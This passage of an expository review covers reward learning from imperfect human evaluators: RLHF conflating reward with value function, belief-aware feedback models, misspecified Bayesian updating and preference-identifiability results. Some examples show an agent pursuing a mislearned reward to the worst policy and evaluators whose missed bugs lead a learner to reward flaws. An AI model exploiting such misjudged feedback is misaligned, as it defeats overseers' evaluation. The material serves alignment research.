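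Let M be 100, and let each attempt to leave the starting area succeed 1% of the time. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the ladder is 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the ladder earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays on the ladder and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can earn. With these numbers, any learned reward for the ladder above about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the key's value, has the same effect.

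The paper defines conflation as a learned reward r̂ that, apart from scale and a constant, mixes the true reward with the optimal value function:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

Here β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the fixed minimum for β, the agent ends up with the worst possible policy if the key is valuable enough and the starting area is hard enough to leave.

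RLHF can produce this mixture if people choose by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes partial return. Suppose every comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point. The reward of the starting point cancels, so the person's choice depends only on how promising the two destinations look. A learner with no term for expectations has to attribute that difference to the destinations' rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if such comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is V plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of r and V.

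This result can occur even when people have no false beliefs. In the ladder example, people correctly expect the ladder to lead to the key, but the learner misinterprets their choices. If their expectations were also wrong, as with the person who thinks the corridor wraps around, the same learner would assign a reward to the left edge because of that false belief.

The proof of severe harm covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V\*. They expect similar failures where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and unrewarding but promising states are easy to stay in. An agent that could easily collect the key again and again would have less reason to stay on the ladder.

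### Misjudging a complete record

All these models assume that a person can recognise what they value when they see it. Lang and Forré drop that assumption by giving each trajectory two lists of features. The first list, λ, records how far each valued feature is really present. The second, ε, holds the person's feature beliefs, or how far they think each one is present. If R lists what each feature is worth to the person, then

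true return = Σ λᵢRᵢ

person's rating = Σ εᵢRᵢ

The person may see the entire trajectory and still have an ε that differs from λ. In the theory, the features and both lists are known, and the learner has to work out R from the ratings.

Suppose an evaluator values correctness at 4 and polish at 1 in the reports she reads. She can't check the difficult reports, so she assumes that the polished ones are correct and the unpolished ones aren't. The lists below give correctness first and polish second.

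| Report | True features, λ | Believed features, ε | Her rating | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, polished, correct | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Difficult, polished, wrong | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Difficult, unpolished, correct | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Easy, polished, wrong | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A naive learner given only the two difficult, polished reports assumes she judged them correctly. She gave both a 5, although only one was correct, so the learner infers that polish is worth 5 and correctness is worth 0.

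A learner that knows her beliefs draws a weaker but sounder conclusion from the same ratings. She believed that both reports were correct and polished, so correctness and polish must be worth 5 together. They could be worth 4 and 1, or 0 and 5. Her rating of the unpolished report doesn't narrow this down, because she thought it had neither feature.

An easy report lets the learner separate the value of polish from the value of correctness. Suppose the report is polished but contains a sum that the evaluator can check and sees is wrong. She gives it a 1, so polish is worth 1. She gave the difficult, polished report a 5, so correctness is worth the other 4. The learner can now value the difficult report, which is also wrong, at 1, even though she still can't find its mistake.

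The same easy report helps the naive learner much less. It now has two polished, wrong reports with ratings of 5 and 1, and nothing in its model accounts for the difference. If it fits the three polished reports by least squares, it estimates that she values polish at 3 and correctness at 2. More easy reports would bring its estimates closer to the truth, but it would keep treating her mistakes about the difficult ones as evidence of her values.

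Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no ambiguity about the return function. A sufficient condition for completeness is that the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of believed features that the person has somewhere in the data. For the difficult, unpolished, correct report, for example,

(1, 0) = (1, 1) − (0, 1)

Its true return is therefore the rating of a report she thinks is correct and polished, minus the rating of one she thinks is only polished. That gives 5 − 1 = 4, although she rated the report itself 0.

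In the paper's example, an evaluator of computer code misses a security vulnerability. If she never notices one in any of the code she rates, her ratings are compatible with a return function that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding one piece of code in which she notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first. The evaluator therefore has to recognise each kind of flaw at least some of the time, but she doesn't have to find every flaw.

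Prior knowledge can replace some of the missing evidence. If the learner's prior specified that correctness was worth four times as much as polish, the total of 5 would determine both values, but they would be correct only if the prior was right.

The weak point is that somebody has to supply the list of believed features. The hurried judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues rejected some of the wrong answers, and some of those rejections could serve as the easy report. But the learner would need to know which errors the judges had recognised, and a record of approvals and rejections doesn't contain that information, because the judges might have rejected a wrong answer merely because it was badly written.

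### When the learner doesn't know the person's concepts

A learner is also unlikely to have an exact list of the features a person has in mind, but Lang and Forré show that it can sometimes use a different set. They define one belief model as covering another if it can reproduce both the true returns and the ratings for every set of values the person might have.

Suppose the learner's model has features for grammar and layout but not for polish, and the evaluator thinks of polish as the average of the two. The learner can value grammar and layout at 0.5 each and reproduce everything the evaluator's concepts imply. This works only if the averaging holds for both the true features and the features the evaluator believes are present. A model with no feature for correctness, or for anything that adds up to it, couldn't cover the evaluator's model.

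A complete covering model leads to the correct return function even though its features aren't the person's own. But a more detailed model usually needs more varied evidence. If every report the evaluator rates has both good grammar and good layout or has neither, her ratings can't show how to divide the value of polish between the two. The learner needs that division to value a report with good grammar and poor layout.

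Lang and Forré demonstrate the trade-off with a hand that can press a button in a 2 × 2 grid. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so she can't tell some arrangements from their mirror images. If mirror images can have different rewards in the model, her ratings can't rule out a reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its reflection, because the two cancel out. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that mirror images are equally valuable, as they are to her.

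For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the activity inside a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, as the features. The learner would run a version of the network that imitates the evaluator's understanding and find the weights that best predict her ratings from that version's activity. It would then apply the same weights to the full network's activity as that network processes the complete record.

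They propose different ways of imitating the evaluator for the two kinds of limitation. If she lacks information that no amount of skill could recover, the same network can stand in for her, provided it sees only what she saw. If she sees everything but misjudges it, the network's judgment has to be made worse than it could be. They suggest either telling the network to judge as a typical human evaluator would, or using a copy saved earlier in training, in the hope that it makes the same mistakes she does.

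The paper reports no experiments on this proposal. An instruction can change what a network writes, but Lang and Forré acknowledge that it may not change the internal activity the method relies on. They also assume an exact covering model and leave the effects of approximation errors to future work. Their main results use numerical ratings. If the feedback consists of comparisons instead, the guarantee may not hold for features taken from a neural network.

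A copy that is too capable could bring back the naive learner's mistake. If the earlier copy detects the error that the evaluator missed in the difficult, polished, wrong report, the learner would infer that she noticed the error and gave the report a 5 anyway. It would then conclude that polish was worth 5 to her. If the copy is not capable enough and misses the error in the easy report, the learner would be unable to explain her rating of 1.

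## Can a failure of reasoning be treated as a missing observation?

Lang and Forré suggest one way to imitate an evaluator who lacks information and another to imitate one who misjudges what she sees. If anything the evaluator failed to work out could be treated as something she failed to see, the missing-sensor account would also cover faulty inference, and a modeller would need only one method. The learner could then calculate the evaluator's beliefs with Bayes' rule once it had the right list of hidden facts.

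### Search depth as a hidden variable

Emmons argued to Filan that a failure of reasoning can be treated as a missing observation, using an example from chess. A player looks ahead by searching a tree whose nodes are positions that could arise. If an AI can examine ten times as many nodes as a person, it "sees" the values of positions that the person can't.

Suppose an evaluator compares two chess moves. One sacrifices a knight and forces checkmate nine moves later. The other wins a pawn but leads to a draw. She can't calculate nine moves ahead, so she gives the sacrifice a 20% chance of winning and the pawn move a 50% chance. If a win is worth 4 to her and anything else 0, the moves score 0.8 and 2, and with β = 1 she picks the pawn move 77% of the time.

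A naive learner concludes that she prefers a pawn to checkmate. A learner that knows her two beliefs can infer from the difference of 1.2 that a win is worth 1.2/0.3 = 4. It doesn't need to know whether she lacked the time to search the game tree or someone covered half the board. This is a good practical reason to apply the mathematics of partial observability even to people who don't literally lack information.

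Emmons acknowledged, however, that his paper with Lang and colleagues proves nothing precise about limits on computation.

### A proof with every line on the page

Chess hides a difficulty, because a person may also be unsure which moves the players will actually make. A mathematical proof removes that uncertainty.

Suppose an evaluator reads a ten-line proof with a mistake in line 7. She can see every symbol but can't tell whether the argument works, so she gives it a 60% chance of being valid. On the missing-sensor account, she must be unable to distinguish a state where the proof is valid from one where it isn't. Both states would have to contain the same ten lines, and those lines are invalid wherever they appear. Bayes' rule assigns probability only to states that could have produced what she saw, so it gives "valid" a probability of 0%.

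Philosophers call the general problem logical omniscience. In the standard model of knowledge, a person knows a claim if it is true in every possible world that fits their information. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so the model implies that everyone knows all of mathematics. Probability has the same problem, since a claim that holds in every possible world gets a probability of 1.

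In 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding impossible worlds to the model. An impossible world contains a contradiction that someone who reasons for only a limited number of steps won't find. The evaluator's 60% can then be the probability she gives to a world in which these same ten lines form a valid proof, so we can treat her doubt as uncertainty about a hidden state.

The modeller now has to decide which impossible worlds to include. If the model allows any contradiction, the evaluator could believe anything, including that line 7 is wrong and the proof is valid. Allowing only well-hidden contradictions requires a measure of which ones the evaluator can detect, and that changes as she thinks.

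Impossible worlds also give the learner something new to infer. Suppose a valid proof is worth 4 to her and an invalid one 0, so she rates this proof at 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If x is the value of the impossible world and y the value of the real one, the learner has to solve

0.6x + 0.4y = 2.4

The true answer is x = 4 and y = 0, but x = 0 and y = 6 fits just as well. No recording will ever show the impossible world, so the learner can't observe her reaction to it and has to assume that she would value it like any other valid proof.

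A modeller could avoid impossible worlds by assuming that the proof's reader saw less than she did. The modeller might assume she noticed only that the proof was ten tidy lines by a competent author, and 60% of such proofs are valid. The hidden states are then other proofs that fit this description, which are logically possible. But she can recite line 7 from memory, so the modeller has to treat her as having read the line when someone asks what it says and as not having read it when someone asks whether it follows.

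Emmons's example suggests treating thinking as a kind of observation, so that checking line 7 is like opening a box. This works best for people who know their own limits. A sound reasoner's belief before looking equals the average of the beliefs they expect to hold afterwards. If the evaluator gives many proofs a 60% chance of being valid and then checks them all thoroughly, about 60% should be valid. If only 20% are, a hidden variable isn't enough to explain her judgement, because she was also wrong about how often such proofs are valid.

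### Feature beliefs don't need a world behind them

Lang and Forré's feature beliefs avoid the problem of impossible worlds because each one is a number that doesn't have to come from a state of the world. The evaluator's belief in the proof's validity is 0.6, its true validity is 0, and her rating of 2.4 implies that validity is worth 2.4/0.6 = 4 to her. The learner can then correctly value this proof at 4 × 0 = 0. The assumption that validity is worth the same wherever it appears is built into the model.

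Feature beliefs can also represent mistakes that uncertainty about possible worlds can't produce. Suppose a medical report states that every patient who took a drug recovered, and also that no patient who failed to recover took the drug. These claims are logically equivalent, so any mixture of possible worlds gives them the same probability. A reader who accepts the first and rejects the second has feature beliefs of (1, 0), which the belief matrix B can't produce.

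Lang and Forré call a belief model faithful if values that agree about every possible trajectory also lead to the same ratings. This reader's belief model isn't faithful, because someone with the same model who valued the first claim at +3 and the second at −3 would get a true return of 0 from every possible report, but would rate this one at 3 rather than 0. Lang and Forré consider faithfulness a reasonable property but don't require it, because people's beliefs may not be that rational.

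With this much freedom, it is easy to fit a model that explains nothing. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", can always reproduce both a person's ratings and their true values. The person's belief about this feature is just how good the thing seems to them. But to write down this model, the learner would already need to know the true values it was trying to infer.

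### A reviewer who never suspects a missed bug

Even when both states are possible, some patterns of belief can't come from missing observations alone. Suppose a reviewer reads programs, each of which is either correct or has a bug. When a program is correct, she is always certain of it. When it has a bug, she still gives "correct" a probability of 90% on average.

Let p be the probability of "correct" that she starts with, somewhere between 0 and 1. If she knows how her observations arise and updates by Bayes' rule, then after observing o she believes

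P(correct | o) = p × P(o | correct) / [p × P(o | correct) + (1 − p) × P(o | bug)]

This equals 1 only if P(o | bug) = 0. She is certain that a program is correct after every observation a correct program can produce, so a program with a bug can never produce any of those observations. It must produce only observations that correct programs never produce, and after those the formula gives 0. Her average belief that a program with a bug is correct would therefore have to be 0%, whatever she can or can't see.

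A mistaken likelihood, a false belief about how observations arise, can easily produce the pattern. Suppose the reviewer starts out 50% confident that a program is correct and finds one bug in ten, but thinks she finds them all. When she finds nothing, she takes P(nothing found | bug) to be 0 and becomes certain that the program is correct. When she finds a bug, her confidence falls to 0. Her average confidence in programs with bugs is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%. An equally skilled reviewer who knew her own detection rate would reach only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45) ≈ 53% after finding nothing.

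The modeller can still treat the missed bugs as missing observations, but must also model the reviewer as having a false belief about how much she misses. Her reasoning may not be at fault for that belief either, for example if nobody told her about the bugs that turned up later.

The impossibility result is exact but fragile, because it depends on complete certainty. Let a be her average belief in "correct" for correct programs and b her average for programs with bugs. A sound reviewer's beliefs have to average out to her starting point:

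p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Suppose a reviewer starts out 90/91 sure, or about 98.9%, that a piece of code has no bugs. If she reasons soundly and catches one bug in eleven, her final confidence will average 99% when the code has no bugs and 90% when it does. But if she says beforehand that she is only 50% sure, and her average for bug-free code is still 99%, sound reasoning limits her average for buggy code to 1%. A record of her final beliefs therefore rules out little unless someone also asked what she believed at the start.

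### Sound updating from a wrong model

Economists have asked when someone who seems to update badly could be applying Bayes' rule to a wrong idea of where the evidence comes from. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, concluded that "anything goes" if nothing restricts what participants believe about the experiment's design. Behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness is then consistent with Bayesian updating. Bayesian updating becomes testable when the experiment limits what participants can suppose, for example by generating the information while they watch.

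When there are two states, a failure of reasoning can be treated as a missing observation only if the person's starting belief lies between the lowest and highest beliefs they can end up with. The reviewer ends at either 0 or 1, so she meets this condition whatever her starting belief. Now consider a colleague who starts out 50% confident that a program is correct, and ends at 100% for every correct program and 90% for every program with a bug. He fails the condition because both final beliefs are above 50%. If he had expected to become more confident whatever he read, he should have been more confident already. Van Fraassen and Halpern defend a similar principle, that a prior must be a weighted average of the possible posteriors, for any method of changing one's mind, not only Bayes' rule.

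Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, showed that even a colleague who grows more confident that a program is correct whatever he sees can be modeled as a Bayesian, if he can expect observations that never come. Suppose he starts out 50% confident that a program is correct. He thinks that 90% of programs with bugs crash immediately and the other 10% merely look odd, while 90% of correct programs look odd and 10% look clean. An odd look then raises his confidence to 90%, and a clean look raises it to 100%. In reality, every program with a bug looks odd, every correct one looks clean, and none crashes.

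A theorem in *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) allows any distribution of final beliefs when the number of states is finite and the prior rules none of them out. But Molavi found that when a quantity has no upper bound, sound updating can't produce beliefs with heavier tails than the prior, meaning beliefs that give far more weight to extreme values than the prior does.

The colleague's imaginary crashes explain his record, but it's hard to see why he would still expect them after reading a few hundred programs. Molavi's result is best read as a warning about what we can infer from people's final beliefs, and it gives no reason to think people hold such theories.

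### How far one wrong model can go

A redescription is more useful if it also predicts what the person will believe next time. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) identifies which common biases a single wrong model can reproduce from every starting belief. Its framework excludes observations that settle the question completely, so it covers the kitchen test strips but not the reviewer. The strips' true rates of positive results are 81% with residue and 1% without, so a positive result should multiply the odds of residue by 81.

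One way to underreact is to multiply the odds by 9, the square root of 81, instead of by 81. If the owner treats negative strips the same way, she behaves exactly like a sound reasoner who thinks that strips turn positive on 59% of counters with residue and 6.6% of counters without it. These two figures describe her behavior whatever she believed before the test. A learner could therefore model her as having that false belief about strips and predict her reaction to them in any kitchen.

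Base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to what one knew beforehand, is different. Suppose the owner takes the square root of her prior odds before multiplying by 81. The table shows what she would believe after one positive strip, and how strong a sound reasoner would have to consider that evidence to reach the same belief.

| Belief before the strip | After a positive strip | After a negative strip | Implied strength of a positive strip |
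|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 16% | 81 |
| 10% | 96% | 6% | 243 |
| 1% | 89% | 1.9% | No consistent model |

The modeller would have to say that she trusts the strip three times as much in a kitchen with a 10% risk as in one with a 50% risk, though the strips are the same. In a kitchen with a 1% risk, she becomes more worried whichever colour the strip shows, so no wrong model of real strips can reproduce her beliefs. Molavi's approach could make the redescription work by adding a third colour that never appears. It would be simpler to say that she neglects the base rate, since this one rule predicts all six of her beliefs.

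When a wrong model exists, there may be many. Suppose an inspection has three possible results, which take an owner from a 50% belief that the counter is clean to 90%, 50% or 10%. She might expect the two extreme results 40% of the time each, or only 5% each. Her belief after the inspection averages 50% under either expectation, and Bohren and Hauser's method can build a model of the inspection from each. She reacts to each result in the same way under both models.

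Her decision about whether to pay for the inspection may differ between the two cases. Suppose approving a clean counter is worth 1, approving a dirty one is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0. The inspection helps only if it makes her 90% confident that the counter is clean, in which case approval is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. She would value the inspection at 0.32 if she expected that result 40% of the time and at 0.04 if she expected it 5% of the time, so she would pay a fee of 0.1 in the first case but not in the second.

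Bohren and Hauser call such an expectation a belief forecast. They prove that a person's reactions and forecast together determine a unique model if the forecast averages to the prior and covers the same beliefs the reactions can produce. A learner that records only approvals does not observe the person's forecast.

### Doubting the source

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, argue that modellers shouldn't be free to explain away apparent errors with any model that fits. They want a plausible, testable account of why the person would believe the model. In their account, the person distrusts the stated source of the information, gives it weight τ and some other source weight 1 − τ, then updates by Bayes' rule.

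One example is a text message asking for money. A family member sends one two-thirds of the time when in need and one-third of the time otherwise. For an acquaintance, the figures are 0.02% and 0.01%. The ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases, so someone who starts at even odds and trusts the message completely should end up 67% sure that the sender is in need. If there is a 1% chance that the message comes from a scammer, who always asks for money, that figure falls only to 66% for the family member but to 50% for the acquaintance, because a request from the acquaintance is now much more likely to be a scam than real.

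A learner that saw only the reaction to the acquaintance might conclude that the person couldn't interpret evidence. Distrust is a better explanation than an arbitrary wrong model because it predicts that people will discount rare messages more than common ones, even when the ratio is the same. Several well-known rules for biased updating predict no such difference. Noor and Yang also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they didn't fully trust the source, so such distrust may be common.

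### An owner who doesn't change her mind

The owner in the earlier example thinks residue is 10% likely, gets a positive strip and still says 10%. A competent reader of the strip would say 90%. The table compares four explanations for her answer, assuming that a second, independent strip also comes up positive. Apart from any differences listed in an explanation, she can see the colours, knows the error rates and updates correctly. In each of the last two columns, she also gets one piece of help after the second strip.

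| Explanation | After the second strip | If someone tells her both colours | If someone tells her the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| She really started at 0.14% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| She couldn't see the colours | 10% | 99.9% | 10% |
| She thinks strips turn positive equally often with and without residue | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| She hasn't combined the numbers | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A different prior is the simplest explanation, since it changes a single number, but it contradicts what she said before the first strip. It also implies that one more strip will be enough to convince her. A missing observation or a wrong model of what her observations mean can also explain why she hasn't moved. A learner that picked the wrong one of these two would expect the wrong kind of help to work.

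In the last row, she knows the prior, the colours and the error rates. No sound reasoner with that information would stay at 10%. A modeller could still call the answer to the calculation a hidden variable, which she would observe when someone worked through it with her. But to explain her 10% until then, the model would have to include a world in which the strips have exactly the error rates she knows and two positive results are still no evidence about the counter. That world is impossible, like the one needed for the ten-line proof.

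## What evidence can tell missing information from faulty reasoning?

We could tell apart the four explanations of the owner's 10% because we controlled what help she received and took her answer as an honest report of her belief. A learner that only watches people has neither advantage. It has to infer from their actions both what they want and how their wants lead to those actions.

### Behaviour alone fits any values

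Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how little such a learner can conclude. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything about the person except their values: what they can observe, how they interpret it, and all their biases. If π describes how the person behaves in every situation, the learner has to find a pair with

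p(R) = π

The theorem assumes the learner knows the policy π and the environment perfectly, so watching for longer wouldn't help. Every reward function R still fits, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π.

The person who steers a robot between two charging docks always presses button A, which sends the robot to the right dock. At least four pairs fit this behavior.

| Planner | Values |
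|---|---|
| She does what she most wants | Prefers the right dock |
| She does what she least wants | Prefers the left dock |
| She presses A whatever she wants | No preference |
| She does what she most wants, but thinks the buttons are swapped | Prefers the left dock |

The top three rows are simple versions of pairs from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Most people would dismiss the second and third as absurd, but that still leaves two sensible explanations with opposite values. The last row also covers both a missing observation and a faulty inference, since she may never have seen the button labels or may have misread them.

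Whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that preferring simpler pairs by this measure favours the absurd ones.

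If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour π, running the planner on the reward produces π. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But adding a few lines to that program gives an absurd pair, such as a planner that always outputs π and a reward that is zero everywhere. Such absurd pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits can be.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic planner-reward pair has to contain more detail. They present this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of "realistic". As an example, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

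Another part of their argument doesn't need that conjecture. Take the realistic pair and put a minus sign in front of both halves, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The behaviour is the same and the program is only a few symbols longer, but the values are reversed. A learner guided by simplicity would have almost no reason to prefer the true values to their opposite. These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right pair of values and reasoning has a very short program, but only by already knowing that pair.

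The learner therefore needs assumptions about what people tend to value or what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

Asking people questions only partly avoids the problem, because answers are also behaviour. An answer is informative only if the learner assumes that people mostly say what they believe, but this is much weaker than the naive learner's assumption that people believe the truth.

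### A likely small loss or an unlikely large one

A learner that assumes people choose whatever has the best expected value still faces an older problem from decision theory. Suppose one person thinks there is a 0.2 chance of losing 10, and another thinks there is a 0.4 chance of losing 5. Both have an expected loss of 2, so both will pay up to 2 for full protection and up to 1 for something that halves the risk. Their choices about protection depend only on probability times loss, so the learner can't tell the two people apart from these choices, however many it observes.

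Suppose two people would each pay up to 2 for protection against a loss. The first expects a loss of 10 with probability 0.2, and the second expects a loss of 5 with probability 0.4. Adding a known stake to the same event can distinguish them. If each also had to pay a fine of 5 when the loss occurred, their expected losses would rise to 0.2 × 15 = 3 and 0.4 × 10 = 4. They would then pay 1 and 2 more for protection, and dividing these increases by 5 gives their beliefs, 0.2 and 0.4. Reddy and colleagues used the same idea when they had people practise on tasks with known rewards.

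The calculation assumes that a fine of 5 hurts as much after the loss as it would have before. Someone whose kitchen has just burned down might find it harder to pay. The learner would then mistake some of that hardship for a stronger belief that the fire would happen.

Even a perfect measurement of a mistaken belief doesn't show whether it came from missing information or faulty inference.

### Changing the evidence or changing the effort

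An experimenter can vary what people see, as with the test strip in the kitchen, or keep that fixed and vary how hard they think about it. For the robot hand, a second camera would give evaluators more information, while allowing them more time with the original clips or paying them for accuracy would only affect how hard they think.

If more time or pay made the evaluators more accurate, the original clips must have contained evidence they weren't using. An improvement from the second camera, like the one from OpenAI's white lines, wouldn't show whether the evaluators had lacked information or had reasoned badly from what they could see.

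If even one careful viewer could sort the original clips correctly, that would show that the clips contain the necessary information. But a hundred failures wouldn't prove that the information was missing, since a more skilled viewer might succeed.

### Recording choices together with the truth

Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what the person saw. It uses a record of what the person chose and what was true each time. The person passes if they could not have done better by switching from one action to another every time they chose the first. The paper calls this condition "no improving action switches".

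Suppose two states are equally likely. Action a yields 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action b does the reverse. If state 1 holds only 40% of the time when someone picks a, then a yields 1 on 40% of those occasions. Picking b instead would have yielded 1 on 60% of them, so the person fails the test.

No hidden signal could make these choices consistent with sound reasoning, because state 1 holds only 40% of the time when the person picks a. A sound reasoner picks a only when their evidence makes state 1 at least 50% likely. Averaged over all the occasions when they pick a, state 1 would therefore hold at least 50% of the time, whatever the evidence was.

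In general, let μ(s) be how often state s occurs, P(a | s) how often the person picks a in that state, and u the payoff. For every action a that the person uses and every alternative b, the test requires

Σₛ μ(s) × P(a | s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

In the example, this means the person must pick a at least as often in state 1 as in state 2.

Anyone who passes the test can be described as a sound reasoner with some signal. The signal could be a recommendation, "pick a" or "pick b", that arrives in each state as often as the person makes that choice. Following it is optimal because passing the test means that switching to the other option wouldn't improve the expected outcome. Caplin and Martin's participants made many mistakes but always passed, so their mistakes are consistent with perceiving imperfectly and choosing the best option given what they perceived.

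### The test needs to know the payoffs

The person who fails the test at 40% would pass if they wanted to lose. Caplin and Martin show that when the states are equally likely and the person's tastes are unknown, almost any record passes, because the modeller can reverse the payoffs. This is the same ambiguity as in the earlier pair with two minus signs.

The test is more demanding when some states are more common than others. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are correct, and a reviewer approves 80% of the correct programs and 40% of the buggy ones.

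| | Correct programs | Programs with bugs |
|---|---|---|
| She approves | 64 | 8 |
| She rejects | 16 | 12 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should have approved the 28 programs she rejected, since most of them were correct. Trying to make mistakes wouldn't explain her choices either, because then she should have rejected the 72 programs she approved.

But she may think missing a bug is worse than rejecting a correct program. If it is k times as bad, her rejections make sense when 12k ≥ 16 and her approvals when 64 ≥ 8k, so both make sense for any k from about 1.3 to 8.

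A learner that assumes she reasons soundly can therefore narrow down her values without data on what she saw. Laidlaw and Russell's learner, by contrast, needed information about what the doctor's observations implied. Caplin and Martin's 2015 version of the paper lists recovering people's utilities from their choices as an application of the test. A learner given the reviewer's values can use the same record to check her reasoning. Without either those values or the assumption that she reasons soundly, it can't distinguish a reviewer who dreads bugs from one who forgets that most programs are correct.

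### What passing and failing leave open

A person can pass the test even if a missing sensor wasn't her only problem. Caplin and Martin deliberately allow the signal to reflect selective attention, rules of thumb and failures of memory. The person who could see every line of a proof but couldn't follow it would pass if she acted on a 60% belief that it was valid and about 60% of such proofs were valid. The test separates people who understand how reliable their impressions are from people who don't, which is not quite the same as separating missing information from faulty inference.

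The test also misses many errors of reasoning. Someone who is 99% sure when the evidence supports only 70% will usually pick the same action as a sound reasoner. The test can also miss bad choices when it averages them with good ones. Suppose state 1 is 90% likely on half the occasions when a person picks a, and 40% likely on the other half, when a is a bad choice. State 1 then holds 65% of the time overall, and the person passes.

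A failure is easier to interpret, but it may still come from missing information. The reviewer might never have learned that 80% of programs are correct. Caplin and Martin assume that people know such facts from trial and error in a familiar setting. Carelessness can also cause a failure. In one of the paper's examples, one state holds 80% of the time, and the person picks each action half the time in both states. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would produce that record without any false belief about programs.

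Small samples are another problem. Someone whose picks of a are right half the time in the long run would, by chance, be right on four or fewer of ten picks about 38% of the time. They would be right on 40 or fewer of 100 picks only about 3% of the time.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to people whose perception has a fixed limit. Such a person should not be able to gain by switching actions, or by using the attention they gave to one problem on another. Suppose a reviewer gets 70% of answers right when a correct answer pays $1 and 80% right when it pays $10, and the problems are otherwise alike. She could have done better on the $1 problems by attending to them as she did to the others, so a fixed limit can't explain her results. Some of the errors that seemed to come from missing information happened because she held back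 effort. If her accuracy had stayed at 70%, her errors could have come from either a poor display or a lack of skill that money couldn't fix.

### Asking people what they believe

Employers' health insurance records show, on a larger scale, how either beliefs or values could explain the same choice. An employee who pays extra for generous cover may dislike financial risk, or may think the cheaper plan is worse than it is. In *Health Insurance for “Humans”*, Handel and Kolstad (2013) separated these explanations by combining records of employees' choices with a survey of what they knew.

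The researchers studied a firm that offered its more than 50,000 employees two health insurance plans. One had comprehensive cover, and the other cost less up front but had a high deductible. A deductible is the amount employees pay themselves before the insurance contributes. Both plans gave access to the same doctors and treatments. The researchers had records of employees' choices and later medical claims, and they surveyed a random sample of 4,500 employees soon after the period for choosing a plan. The questions covered each plan's financial terms and doctors, the employees' own likely medical spending, and the time and trouble they expected each plan to involve.

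About 20% of employees wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors or treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. Both groups were much more likely to choose it. Those with the false belief gave up $2,267 more on average by choosing the comprehensive plan than correctly informed employees did. A model trained only on the choices would have to treat that money as what employees gave up to avoid risk.

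To estimate how much people dislike risk, Handel and Kolstad used the utility function u(x) = −e^(−γx), where a larger γ means more aversion to risk. They illustrated the results with a bet that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000 and a 50% chance of losing some amount. The table shows the loss at which the average employee would be indifferent between taking and refusing the bet. Someone who didn't mind risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000.

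| What the model includes | Acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Choices and health risks only | $367 |
| Also the tendency to keep last year's plan | $812 |
| Also information and expected hassle, from the survey | $913 |

Most of the change comes from inertia, which the researchers estimated without the survey by comparing new employees with existing ones. The survey's contribution looks small in dollars but is larger in γ, which falls from about 0.00023 to 0.0001 between the second and third rows. The survey also affects the policy estimates. If the firm removed the comprehensive plan, the estimated harm from extra risk would be $148 per person without the survey measures and $62 with them. Handel and Kolstad's 2015 article also reports that these measures were important predictors of choice.

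People answered the survey after choosing a plan. Those who had picked the comprehensive plan had little reason to learn about the high-deductible plan, so some of their ignorance might be a result of the choice. Handel and Kolstad ran several checks for problems like this, but acknowledged that random variation in what people knew would have been better evidence. They also expect the results to differ elsewhere. For example, if employees had overrated the high-deductible plan, correcting for their beliefs could have raised the estimate of risk aversion.

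The survey's main limitation for our question is that it recorded what employees believed but not how they came to believe it. An employee who answered "not sure" may have lacked information, or may have read a confusing brochure. One who was confidently wrong may have reasoned badly, or may have been misinformed by a colleague. Separating these cases would require a record of what each employee had read or heard.

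### Salt, sugar and carelessness

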